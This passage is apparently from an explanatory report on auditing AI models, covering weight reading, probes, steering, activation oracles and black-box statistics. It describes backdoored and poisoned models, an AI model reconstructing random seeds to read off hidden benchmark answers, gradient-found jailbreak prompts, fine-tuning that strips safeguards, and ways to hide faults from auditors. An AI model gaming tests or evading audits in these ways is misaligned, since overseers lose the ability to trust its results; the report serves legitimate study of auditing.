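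The team trained small versions of the open-source language model Olmo, with 190 million parameters. Poisoned examples taught some of them to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. The team put the weights of a clean and a poisoned model in a folder as plain text, told Astra that one of the two was poisoned, and asked which. Astra could open the files but couldn't run any code. The team also tested adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how a base model behaves. Two gave the model a harmless personality, such as explaining things as if to a child. Two malicious ones made it lie all the time or run a scam. Another test paired a harmless adapter with one that contained a backdoor. The table also shows the results for Qwen3.8-27B, the model on Willison's laptop.

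| Task | Astra | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Find the model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 | 23 of 28 |
| Find the model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 | 8 of 21 |
| Find the malicious personality | 23 of 32 | 14 of 32 |
| Find the adapter with a backdoor | 13 of 32, or 17 of 32 with more reasoning | No better than chance |
| Name the trigger or describe the harmful behaviour | Never | Never |

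Guessing by coin toss would get at least seven out of ten right about one time in six, so the second result is weak evidence of any ability. It would get at least 23 out of 32 right about one time in a hundred. But these 32 attempts used only four adapters, and Astra may have picked up on some peculiarity of those four. It looked at which layers had changed most and never identified that one adapter made the model lie and another made it run a scam.

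Even where Astra scored perfectly, its explanation was wrong. A few special tokens that rarely occur in ordinary text had trained weights in the poisoned model but seemed to have kept their starting values in the clean one. Astra took these tokens for the trigger, but their weights had probably changed because the team drew the gibberish from the whole vocabulary. As with the games, the weights attached to the inputs reflected what had appeared in training. For the model poisoned afterwards, Astra mostly concluded, also wrongly, that someone had trained it to stop early.

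The task was also easier than a real audit, because Astra knew that exactly one of the two models was poisoned and could compare it with the clean one. A hospital that downloads a model has a single file and doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it. The hospital might learn more from a system built for the purpose. *Computation, not weight access* (2026), an audit of clinical prediction networks, describes *Weight Oracles*, which trains a language model specifically to diagnose faults such as backdoors in small networks from their raw weights.

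Evidence on subtler faults is mixed. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra pairs of small language models, having trained one model in each pair to be sycophantic, that is, to tell users what they want to hear. Astra failed to identify the sycophantic model from the weights alone in all four attempts. In Kundu's test, Claude succeeded in all six attempts on pairs that Kundu had trained himself. Claude could use code to analyse the weights, and had the vocabulary and the numbers that represent each token, so it could connect patterns in the weights with words. Both Astra and Claude knew which trait to look for.

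### Written and trained networks

Some networks can be read completely. Takehi and colleagues also asked Astra to write the weights of a Breakout player from scratch, given only the rules and code of the game. Goworek and colleagues then gave that network to Claude and to a separate copy of Astra and asked each for an equivalent Python program. Both models could analyse the weights with code but couldn't run the network. Their programs each chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The programs also showed that the network ignores the bricks, which someone who only watched it play might have missed. Two of its units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there.

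This works because Astra designed a program and turned it into weights. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights were nonzero, and many of those were in the hundreds, so its units acted as on/off switches. A network that learns the game by trial and error uses nearly all its weights, typically at values around 0.08, and spreads its strategy across them. Most tasks people train networks for have no neat program to write down. When the team asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, the result was right about 50% of the time, compared with 97% for a trained network. The models people want explained are trained, so the exact translation of a written network is poor evidence about them.

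Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani found the same divide on a much larger scale. Their benchmark contains 1,461 problems in which Astra had to build, change or analyse a small network. It could write code and run the network up to 50 times, but couldn't train anything. It solved 1,218 of the problems (83%), including all 448 in which the weights alone determine the answer. In one task, a network contained six counters and Astra had to say how many steps each output would take to repeat, a number that could exceed ten trillion. It read the counters from the weights and calculated the answer with a theorem about remainders, without running the network. It even passed when the network's author had shuffled and rescaled the units to hide the design.

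Of the 243 failures, 241 involved trained weights, and in 228 the right answer also depended on how the network behaved on real data that Astra hadn't seen. Astra still solved 69% of the problems with both features. It often failed because it relied on an unchecked assumption. In one task, it had to merge two photo classifiers in which half of certain units did nothing useful, and in the harder versions the researchers had trained the idle units to look active on artificial images. Astra tested the units on artificial images and kept the wrong ones. Its successes fell from 10 out of 10 to 2 out of 10 as this training became stronger. Two short programs that measured only how much each unit's weights had changed solved 29 of the 30 harder cases. Someone could use a similar trick to hide a fault from an auditor, but the auditor might still catch it with the right comparison.

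Impressive results on the benchmark can be misleading. In early versions of some tasks, Astra tried 25 times to reconstruct the random numbers used to set the network's starting weights, and succeeded 15 times. In at least one case, it could then read off the hidden answer. The researchers excluded these solutions and rebuilt the tasks. On one of the rebuilt tasks, Astra's successes dropped from four out of five to none.

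Newer models may do much better on trained networks. On 30 problems from tasks where Astra had done badly, Astra solved 13 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 29. None of the three open-weight models tested solved more than six.

### What the critics leave standing

Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, accuses Takehi and colleagues of presenting different techniques as one. Only three of their experiments used raw weights with no code, all on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights: naming the game, naming the shape, and repairing a network that drove a simulated car. Astra wrote Python programs in every experiment on a language model, and it could also run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems in the edit that stopped Qwen's loops.

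The difference between reading weights directly and analysing them with programs matters more as models get larger. In Kundu's most compact format, each weight takes up about 2.6 tokens of text. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, so its weights would take up nearly three trillion tokens, too many for any language model to read number by number. The language model would have to write programs that select and summarise parts of the file, as human researchers do.

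Goedecke thinks a skilled human could have done everything in the original post. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, whose comment Goworek and colleagues cite, called the paper cool but thought it showed a model that is surprisingly good at "old school mechanistic interpretability research". The experiments on copying heads support both views. A copying head is a part of a language model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and repeats what came next. Astra found these heads in three small language models by multiplying certain blocks of weights together, a method researchers had published years before. Claude did much the same in Kundu's replication and found the right head in all 15 attempts, though it often named a few others too. Kundu knew which head was right because he had run the full models and measured it.

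These criticisms refute the idea that language models have special insight into weights. They do less to weaken the practical case for using the models, because a regulator or patients' group may not have a skilled person available. Kundu's 15 attempts cost about $21 in total. Goworek and colleagues argue that interpretability methods already produce far more material than people can inspect, and that a model that did this repetitive work competently would be useful even if it were not superhuman.

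The post's most famous result, the edit to Qwen, relied less on reading weights than the post's title suggests. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW and colleagues at UC San Diego, 2026) shows that the edit is equivalent to a form of activation steering, an established technique that pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction while it runs. Astra found the direction with the help of short texts it had written, some with repetition and some without.

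## What running and altering a model reveals

Activation steering requires running the model, as do most methods researchers use to explain a model's behaviour. Someone who holds the weights can enter the question that led the clinic's chatbot to recommend ibuprofen, record the activations at every layer, change some of them and see whether the answer changes. Doing this with a large model takes a lot of hardware.

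### Running the model

The memory that the weights take up, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight.

| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight model | 8 billion | 16 gigabytes | 4 gigabytes |
| Typical very large model | 1 trillion | 2 terabytes | 0.5 terabytes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 terabytes | 1.4 terabytes |

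A trillion-parameter model needs at least 25 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, a common size in data centres, if its weights are stored at 16 bits, or seven if they are stored at 4 bits. The activations take a little more memory. A mixture of experts such as Ergo reduces calculation but not memory, because the next token may need any of its blocks of weights. Training all the weights with standard methods takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 terabytes for a trillion parameters. Partly because of these memory requirements, outside researchers mostly experiment on models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and their results may not hold for the largest models.

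Compressing a model to 4 bits per weight rounds every weight to one of 16 levels, usually with a separate scale for each small block of weights. Each rounding error is small, but the errors pass through every layer. If the full model gives "paracetamol" a score of 4.02 and "ibuprofen" 4.00, a shift of 0.03 in one score can reverse their order. Particular answers may change while average test scores hardly move, and someone could train a model to misbehave only after rounding. If a clinic runs a compressed copy, an investigator should test that copy and ask it the same question many times.

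### Which words mattered

Gradients offer a quick estimate of how much each word in the question contributed to the score for "ibuprofen". If s is the score and xᵢ is one of the input numbers, then

contribution of xᵢ = xᵢ × ∂s/∂xᵢ

where ∂s/∂xᵢ is the gradient, the rate at which s changes when xᵢ changes slightly. Adding up the contributions of all the numbers that represent a word gives the word's total. The single unit worked out earlier, with the weights 0.5, −1 and 0.25, gives an output of 1 for the inputs 2, 1 and 4. Its gradients are simply its weights, so the contributions are 1, −1 and 1, and they add up to the output.

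The method fails when a small change and a large change have different effects. For the inputs 0, 3 and 4, the unit's sum is −2 and its output is 0. A slight change to any input leaves the output at 0, so all the gradients are zero and no input seems to matter. But lowering the second input from 3 to 0 would raise the output to 1. Similarly, if the man wrote both "warfarin" and "blood thinner", and either alone would have affected the answer, both may get low scores. The scores are useful for choosing which words to delete in a real test, but they can't replace it.

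Gradients also help testers find inputs that make a model fail. An algorithm uses the gradients to change a prompt repeatedly until a harmful answer becomes likely. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a person would be unlikely to think of them. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights are private, were prompts that researchers had found using an open model's gradients.

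### Reading activations

Even in a small model, the activations for one token at one layer form a list of several thousand numbers, which researchers treat as a vector, h. A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from it:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here p is the probability that the property is present, and w·h means multiplying the matching numbers in w and h and adding up the products. The researcher fits w and b to labelled examples.

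Suppose that activations have only three numbers, and a researcher wants to know whether the clinic's model registers that a patient takes a blood thinner. She records activations for questions from patients who take one and from patients who don't, and the averages are (3, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 0). A simple probe uses the difference between them, w = (2, 0, 2), and sets b to −6 so that the point halfway between the averages gets a probability of one half. The activation for the man's question is (3, 2, 1), so

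w·h + b = (2 × 3) + (0 × 2) + (2 × 1) − 6 = 2

and p is 0.88. The information seems to be there. But if the patients on blood thinners also wrote longer questions, the probe may have learned to detect length, so she should test it on short questions about warfarin and long ones about hay fever. Even a perfect probe wouldn't show that later layers use what it reads.

Casper and colleagues suggest that a failed probe can be informative too. If no classifier could predict from a model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, this would be good evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers to the user's politics. Establishing this would take many failed probes, however, because one simple probe may miss information that is in another layer or that can't be extracted with a weighted sum.

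The logit lens needs no labelled examples. A language model gets its scores for the next token by multiplying the final activation by a matrix, W. The logit lens does the same with the activation hₗ from an earlier layer:

probabilities = softmax(W × norm(hₗ))

where norm rescales the activation and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "bleeding" is near the top of the resulting list, the model may be representing that risk even if its answer never mentions it. The method assumes that all layers represent words in the same way, which is roughly true of the last few layers but not of the early ones.

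Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrected for this difference. For each layer of Anthropic's Claude models, they calculated a matrix, Jₗ, which gives the average effect of a small change in hₗ on the final activations at that token and later ones. They took the average over a thousand prompts. Their Jacobian lens is then

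probabilities = softmax(W × norm(Jₗ × hₗ))

and it lists the words that an activation tends to make the model say, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues argue that these word-like representations form a small shared workspace that the model uses to report and to reason, while much routine processing bypasses it.

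The lens can only identify concepts that can be expressed as a single token, and it doesn't show how those concepts are related. Its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and some lists from later layers make no sense either. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a harmful habit might become so automatic that it no longer passes through the workspace. A list with nothing suspicious in it therefore doesn't show that a model is safe.

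Sparse autoencoders look for concepts that nobody has specified. They rest on the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than an activation has numbers, so that each number plays a part in many concepts. The autoencoder learns a long list of directions, d₁, d₂ and so on, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty, λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + …), which keeps most of the amounts a₁, a₂, … at zero. A person or a language model then looks at the texts in which each direction is most active and gives the direction a name.

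Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so nothing ensures that the directions mean anything to a person. A label can also be wrong and still predict when a direction is active. For example, a direction labelled "blood thinners" might respond to signs that a patient is elderly.

### Descriptions in words

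Some newer tools produce sentences instead of lists. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The researcher writes a question with some placeholder tokens in front of it. At each placeholder, the software adds an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h, scaled to the same length:

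h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The oracle then answers in ordinary text. Its training uses about a million examples with known answers, such as which words came next, and takes only ten processor-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters. One test used models that gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. It often guessed wrong, and it hadn't been trained to express uncertainty.

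*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) showed that part of this problem lies in how people use the tool. On a test for sycophancy, an oracle answered "No" so often that it was right only 50% of the time. But how strongly it favoured "No" over "Yes" separated sycophantic from non-sycophantic cases well, with an AUROC of 0.83 (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect). In a secret-word test, Bauer and colleagues asked each question ten times and kept only answers that at least eight attempts agreed on. This raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left an answer for only 19.4% of the questions.

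An oracle's correct answer can still be misleading, because the oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone. Such an answer reveals nothing about the model beyond what the transcript shows.

The natural language autoencoder, or NLA, learns without known answers. In the version by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one copy of the model turns an activation into a short text, and a second copy turns the text back into an activation. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction,

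‖h − ĥ‖²

and for three Claude models the reconstructions captured 60 to 80% of the variation between activations.

Anthropic uses NLAs to audit its models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's texts suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This hypothesis led the researchers to faulty training examples that confirmed it, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not. An outsider with only the weights could have formed the hypothesis but could not have checked it against the training data.

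The texts NLAs produce also contain many false claims. For an input about Korean history, for instance, the text may name a king the input never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of such errors stayed roughly flat during training, so they trust general themes more than details, and trust claims more if they recur at neighbouring tokens. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that standard training made the texts more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more and more unsupported details.

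Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the errors with a short final stage of training in which a language model penalised false claims. When they applied the penalty throughout training, the texts became vague. They also found that long training made NLAs worse at some auditing tasks, such as identifying when a book was written, even as the reconstructions improved.

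This fits Šekrst and Geld's main objection, that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does, just as a hospital number identifies a patient without describing the illness. The objection means that a claim about the model's reasoning needs evidence from another method, though NLAs can still be useful.

### Changing activations

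The most direct evidence comes from changing an activation and letting the model continue. Steering adds a vector v with a chosen strength α, and ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along v:

steering: h′ = h + αv

ablation: h′ = h − ((h·v) / (v·v)) v

In the blood-thinner example, let v be the probe's direction, (2, 0, 2), and α be 1. Steering turns the man's activation from (3, 2, 1) into (5, 2, 3). For ablation, h·v and v·v are both 8, so the formula subtracts v once and leaves (1, 2, −1). Now suppose two models have the same original activation, (3, 2, 1), but their later layers compute the score for "ibuprofen" differently. Model A multiplies the three numbers by 1, 1 and −1 and adds the results, and model B does the same with 0, 3 and −2.

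| | Activation | Probe's probability of a blood thinner | "Ibuprofen" score in A | "Ibuprofen" score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (3, 2, 1) | 0.88 | 4 | 4 |
| Steered | (5, 2, 3) | 0.99995 | 4 | 0 |
| Ablated | (1, 2, −1) | 0.002 | 4 | 8 |

The probe works equally well on both models, and both give ibuprofen the same score at first. In model A, the information about the blood thinner can be read but doesn't affect the choice of painkiller. In model B, it lowers ibuprofen's score, but not enough. The models need different repairs, and probing alone can't show which repair each one needs.

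Gurnee and colleagues also found, in Claude Sonnet 4.5, that a representation can be readable during two tasks but cause the model's behaviour in only one. They gave the model a passage in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" showed up in the Jacobian lens whatever task followed. They then measured how much of each activation lay along the directions for "Spanish" and "French", and swapped the two amounts. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

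Such swaps often fail. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 legs to 6, but on 50 questions that depend on an unstated intermediate step, swaps produced the expected answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A broader test checked whether one swap works for many purposes, such as whether replacing France with China changes the capital, the language and the continent. It succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the swap was applied at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had barely detected. The model may not use those concepts, or it may represent them along directions that the lens doesn't find, and the experiment doesn't show which.

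In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues split the directions that probes had found into a part that the lens could express in words and a remainder. The first part accounted for 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% when they held the workspace fixed so that the remainder couldn't act through it. Most of what a probe reads may therefore have little effect on the answer.

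Patching, a related method, copies activations from one run to another. The researcher could run the question about warfarin, run it again with a harmless vitamin in place of the drug, and copy one layer's activations from the second run into the first. If the chatbot's answer changes to the one it gives for the vitamin, the copied activations carry the information the answer depends on. She can repeat this for each layer and token to find where the model uses that information.

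These methods can also mislead. Strong steering can make a model incoherent, so that any change in its answer means little. Ablation may have no effect because the model holds the same information elsewhere. Even a successful change can be hard to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an NLA's description of a half-written rhyme, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", and turned the difference between the two descriptions into a steering vector. Applying the vector changed Claude Opus 4.6's rhyme about half the time. In a similar experiment, they edited a description of which answers would earn a reward, and the model's answers changed accordingly. They concluded that they had changed what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the vector may simply have acted like an added instruction. The experiment shows that the activation influences the answer, but not that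 the activation should be called a belief.

### Tracing a circuit

Circuit tracing tries to follow the whole path from input to output. Sparse autoencoders are not enough for this. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, explains that each direction a sparse autoencoder finds typically combines a very large number of a layer's units, and each unit applies its own nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. A complete diagram would be too large to use.

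Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a replacement for the difficult layers, made of components that are easier to interpret and that imitate the originals. For a given prompt, the contribution of one component to another is roughly

activation of the first × effect on the second of a small change in the first

and the largest contributions form a diagram called an attribution graph. In the best-known example, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph ran from "Dallas" through a component for Texas to "Austin". When they suppressed that component and activated one for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

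Šekrst and Geld treat this as the best available standard, because the original model's answer could have shown the graph to be wrong. They still see two weaknesses: the components belong to the replacement model, which may produce the right outputs in a different way from the original, and each graph takes a lot of expert work and covers only one prompt. One way to test the method is to apply it where the mechanism is already known, as the research company Goodfire did in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*.

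### Training the model further

A model may be able to do things that it never does in ordinary use. Developers often train models to refuse harmful requests, but this can leave the underlying ability in place. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which further training on a small number of examples undid such safeguards almost entirely. An auditor can do the same on purpose. Fine-tuning computes an error L on each batch of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce it:

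new W = W − η × ∂L/∂W

where η sets the size of the step. If the model then gives detailed instructions for making a poison, anyone who downloads the weights could get them too.

It is hard to tell whether training revealed an ability or taught it. In the clinic's case, the researcher could train the model to warn about a dozen dangerous drug combinations and then ask it about others. If it now warns about warfarin and ibuprofen, which weren't in the training examples, it probably had that knowledge before. If it needs thousands of examples, they may have supplied the knowledge. If it still gives no warning, that is weak evidence that it lacks the ability, because better examples might have brought it out. These results are evidence of what the model can do, but they don't explain its original answer.

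### Testing an explanation

Suppose the researcher concludes that the clinic's model recommended ibuprofen because it represented the blood thinner too weakly. Several tests can show whether this explanation is faithful. Strengthening the representation of the blood thinner should change the recommendation, while an equally large change in an unrelated direction should not. Strengthening that representation also shouldn't affect answers about hay fever. The explanation should also predict what the model does in new cases, such as when the man writes a brand name instead of "warfarin". A chatbot's own account of its reasons needs the same tests.

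In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a large test of prediction. Their software looks for odd behaviour in real conversations, then edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, Google's open-weight model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. After the software renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30. An investigation like this costs one or two dollars and doesn't use the model's internals.

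They then asked a strong language model to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. Some predictors saw only the transcript, while others could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. These tools influenced the predictions, but none improved them, because misleading output cancelled out the useful output. The tools' output typically mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour without connecting the two. For edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's text stated a cause in only 0.6% of cases.

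This is a serious failure for tools that are supposed to explain behaviour, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) also reports mixed results. But Karvonen and colleagues let the predictors only read activations. They excluded steering and patching because a predictor that could intervene might simply obtain the answer. The result is therefore a reason to follow up any reading with an intervention, not to give up on a model's internals. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would do in other circumstances. If so, better reading tools won't help much with such predictions.

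Accurate reconstruction cannot replace these tests. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) notes that a tool can reproduce the activations from an edited prompt well without reproducing the resulting behaviour. Readers should also check what a paper means by "faithful". *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), which audits 1,517 claims from an NLA for an open Qwen model, judges each claim separately and does not use "faithful" to mean that a claim describes what the model computes next.

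### What a developer could provide without the weights

Anyone with an open-weight model can now use many of these methods without building them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code, along with trained NLAs for several open models. The website Neuronpedia lets visitors try these NLAs in a browser and also shows Jacobian lens results for open models. Karvonen and colleagues published their activation oracles, which worked on fine-tuned versions of a model without being retrained, so an oracle for the original model might work on the clinic's modified copy.

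The table shows what someone investigating a closed model would need for each method.

| Method | What the investigator needs | Possible without receiving the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Input attribution and gradient-based attacks | Gradients for chosen inputs | Yes, if the developer calculates them |
| Probes and sparse autoencoders | Activations, in very large numbers for autoencoders | Yes |
| Logit lens and Jacobian lens | Activations and one or two matrices | Yes, if the developer supplies the matrices or the word lists |
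| Activation oracles and NLAs | Activations, and normally a copy of the model to train | Yes, if the developer trains the tool |
| Steering, ablation and patching | A way to change activations during a run | Yes, through a suitable interface |
| Circuit tracing | Activations and gradients from all layers, and a way to change activations | In principle, with much help from the developer |
| Fine-tuning | A way to train the model on chosen data | Yes, as OpenAI allowed for GPT-3.5 |
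| Reading or comparing weight files, and running the model independently | The weights | No |

Only the last row strictly requires the weights, but some of what a developer might provide could reveal them. Casper and colleagues warn that auditors who receive the products of weights and activations may be able to reconstruct the weights, whereas sharing a small subset of the weights themselves is probably harmless. Developers could therefore have good reasons to refuse some requests, and Casper and colleagues recommend a procedure for settling such disputes. They also describe an arrangement in which auditors develop their tests on a mock model, to which they have full access, and the developer then runs the tests on the real one. This protects the weights, but the auditors have to trust that the developer ran the tests on the right model.

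## Weight access compared with behavioural testing

An auditor without access to a model's weights can still send it questions and count the answers, and some investigations need nothing more. If a health regulator wants to know whether a clinic's chatbot tells women with chest pain to wait more often than it tells men with the same symptom, it has to look at the chatbot's answers to both. The regulator needs enough answers to be sure of any difference, and its questions have to resemble those that patients ask.

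### What a number of queries can show

Suppose the regulator sends the chatbot n requests from women and n from men, and compares how often it tells each group to wait. It wants to estimate the gap to within a margin m with 95% confidence, which means that if it repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of its estimates would fall within m of the true gap. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, it needs about

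n = (1.96 / m)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))

requests from each group, where 1.96 is the standard multiplier for 95% confidence. The last factor is largest when both rates are 50%, and is then 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. For a margin of 3 percentage points,

n = (1.96 / 0.03)² × 0.5 ≈ 2,130

so the test takes about 4,260 queries in total. Halving the margin would take four times as many. If both rates are near 5%, about 405 requests per group are enough for the same margin, but 3 points is then a large error compared with the rates themselves.

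The regulator can often use fewer queries if it sends each request twice and changes only the patient's sex, because most of the variation between requests then cancels out. However, this measures only the effect of the patient's stated sex. If women tend to describe chest pain differently from men, and the chatbot treats their descriptions as less serious, the paired test won't detect that difference.

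Rare failures need a different calculation. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in n queries is (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor who has seen none can rule out, with 95% confidence, every p for which that chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3 / n

so 3,000 safe answers in a row put the failure rate below about 1 in 1,000. If a million patients ask such questions, that still allows for up to 1,000 dangerous answers. To get the bound down to one in a million, the auditor would need three million safe answers.

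Both calculations assume that the queries are a random sample of the questions the chatbot will receive. If all 3,000 test questions contain the word "warfarin", the bound doesn't cover patients who write a brand name. If the questions are slight variations on one question, they provide much less evidence than 3,000 randomly sampled questions would. Casper and colleagues note more generally that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

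The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of comparisons. Suppose the regulator compares men and women on twenty symptoms and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. Even if the chatbot treats everyone alike, the regulator should expect one false alarm. Cen and Alur warn that repeated audits have the same problem, and that reusing the same data for several audits invalidates the basic statistical guarantees.

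Anyone who has the weights can run all these tests, as often as their hardware allows. They can also keep their questions secret from the developer, who could otherwise adjust the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. To test the clinic's own instructions and filters, though, the regulator has to query the chatbot that patients use.

### The argument over minimum access

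In 2021, while lobbying the European Union on its draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quoted this claim in 2024, called it unsubstantiated, and argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit.

A black-box auditor, who can only test a system's behaviour, can't study its parts separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the refusal may come from a filter that checks its answers, while the model behind the filter would have complied. A system can also pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way, which may affect cases outside the test. Black-box findings are also of limited use for fixing a model. The developer can train it on the examples it got wrong, but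 this may not remove the cause.

Casper and colleagues' most ambitious argument is that understanding a model's calculations could help prove that it is safe. Testing can reveal failures but can't show that none remain. Someone who understood the calculations thoroughly could predict the model's behaviour for whole classes of inputs, and so have evidence that a certain kind of failure doesn't occur. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have achieved this kind of understanding only for simple tasks. Their argument is a reason to develop such methods, but auditors can't yet rely on them for a large model.

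In the same year, Cen and Alur asked what minimum access an auditor needs. They considered access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its architecture without the weights) and the trained model. Developers can get very different models from the same data, procedure or architecture, so an auditor can't determine how the deployed model behaves without access to the trained model. Black-box access is the weakest form of that access. It also exposes few trade secrets, works on systems of any design, and lets the auditor test situations that haven't yet come up. Such tests would be less reliable with human recruiters, who could easily hide their prejudices while an auditor watched them assess made-up applications.

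They overstate this last point when they write that the results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. A company that recognises an auditor's queries can answer them differently, a kind of manipulation they list among the problems for future work.

Cen and Alur rank access to the weights as strictly stronger than access to token probabilities, which is stronger than black-box access. But they conclude that no form of access is uniformly better than the others, because stronger access also puts more trade secrets and private data at risk and requires more expertise.

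Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test to decide when black-box access is not enough. The auditor states a requirement, chooses what to presume, and works out what evidence would overturn the presumption. If the law presumes that a clinic's chatbot treats men and women alike, the clinic gains by handing over as little data as possible, because small samples rarely provide enough evidence to overturn the presumption. If the law presumes unequal treatment, the clinic has to supply enough evidence to show otherwise. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires audits of the rates at which a tool selects different groups. Because that law concerns outcomes, Cen and Alur see no clear need for anything beyond black-box access and a suitable set of test cases. They think more may be needed to check, for example, whether a developer has removed someone's data from a model.

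The two papers are compatible, because black-box access can be a necessary minimum for an audit and still be insufficient. Cen and Alur acknowledge that black-box audits can't reveal a developer's intentions and don't necessarily show how to correct a fault. The practical disagreement is about how much an auditor gains from each further level of access, which depends on the task.

### Three tasks under different levels of access

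Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured that gain in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* For each of three tasks, they trained a small neural network as the auditor and varied its access to the model, its number of queries, and its size. At the lowest level of access, the auditor received only the model's output. The next level added the score or probabilities behind the output, and further levels added the activations of hidden layers, starting with the layer closest to the output.

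The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes and gave the auditor between 4 and 100 queries. A larger auditor network reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, except with the smallest auditor networks. More access to the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

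In the second task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input, as a company might do to hide discrimination. Goyal and colleagues chose substitute inputs that reversed the decision but left the model's confidence about the same. An auditor who saw only the decisions did no better than chance (AUROC about 0.50), however many queries they had. On average, seeing the score added 0.08 to the AUROC, the last hidden layer added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the first layer, which is closest to the input, added another 0.05.

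Access was decisive for this task, since extra queries were useless without it. But even with these gains, the average AUROC was only about 0.69, which would leave an auditor with many false alarms or many missed cases. Goyal and colleagues varied access to activations, not to weights, and the difference matters a great deal for this task because an auditor with the weights wouldn't need a detector. She could run the query on her own copy and compare the result with the one the developer reported. If the results differed, she would still have to rule out that the developer had deployed another version of the model or, with a chatbot, that random sampling of words had caused the difference.

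The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true or false after being told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The auditor saw the question and the reply but not the instruction.

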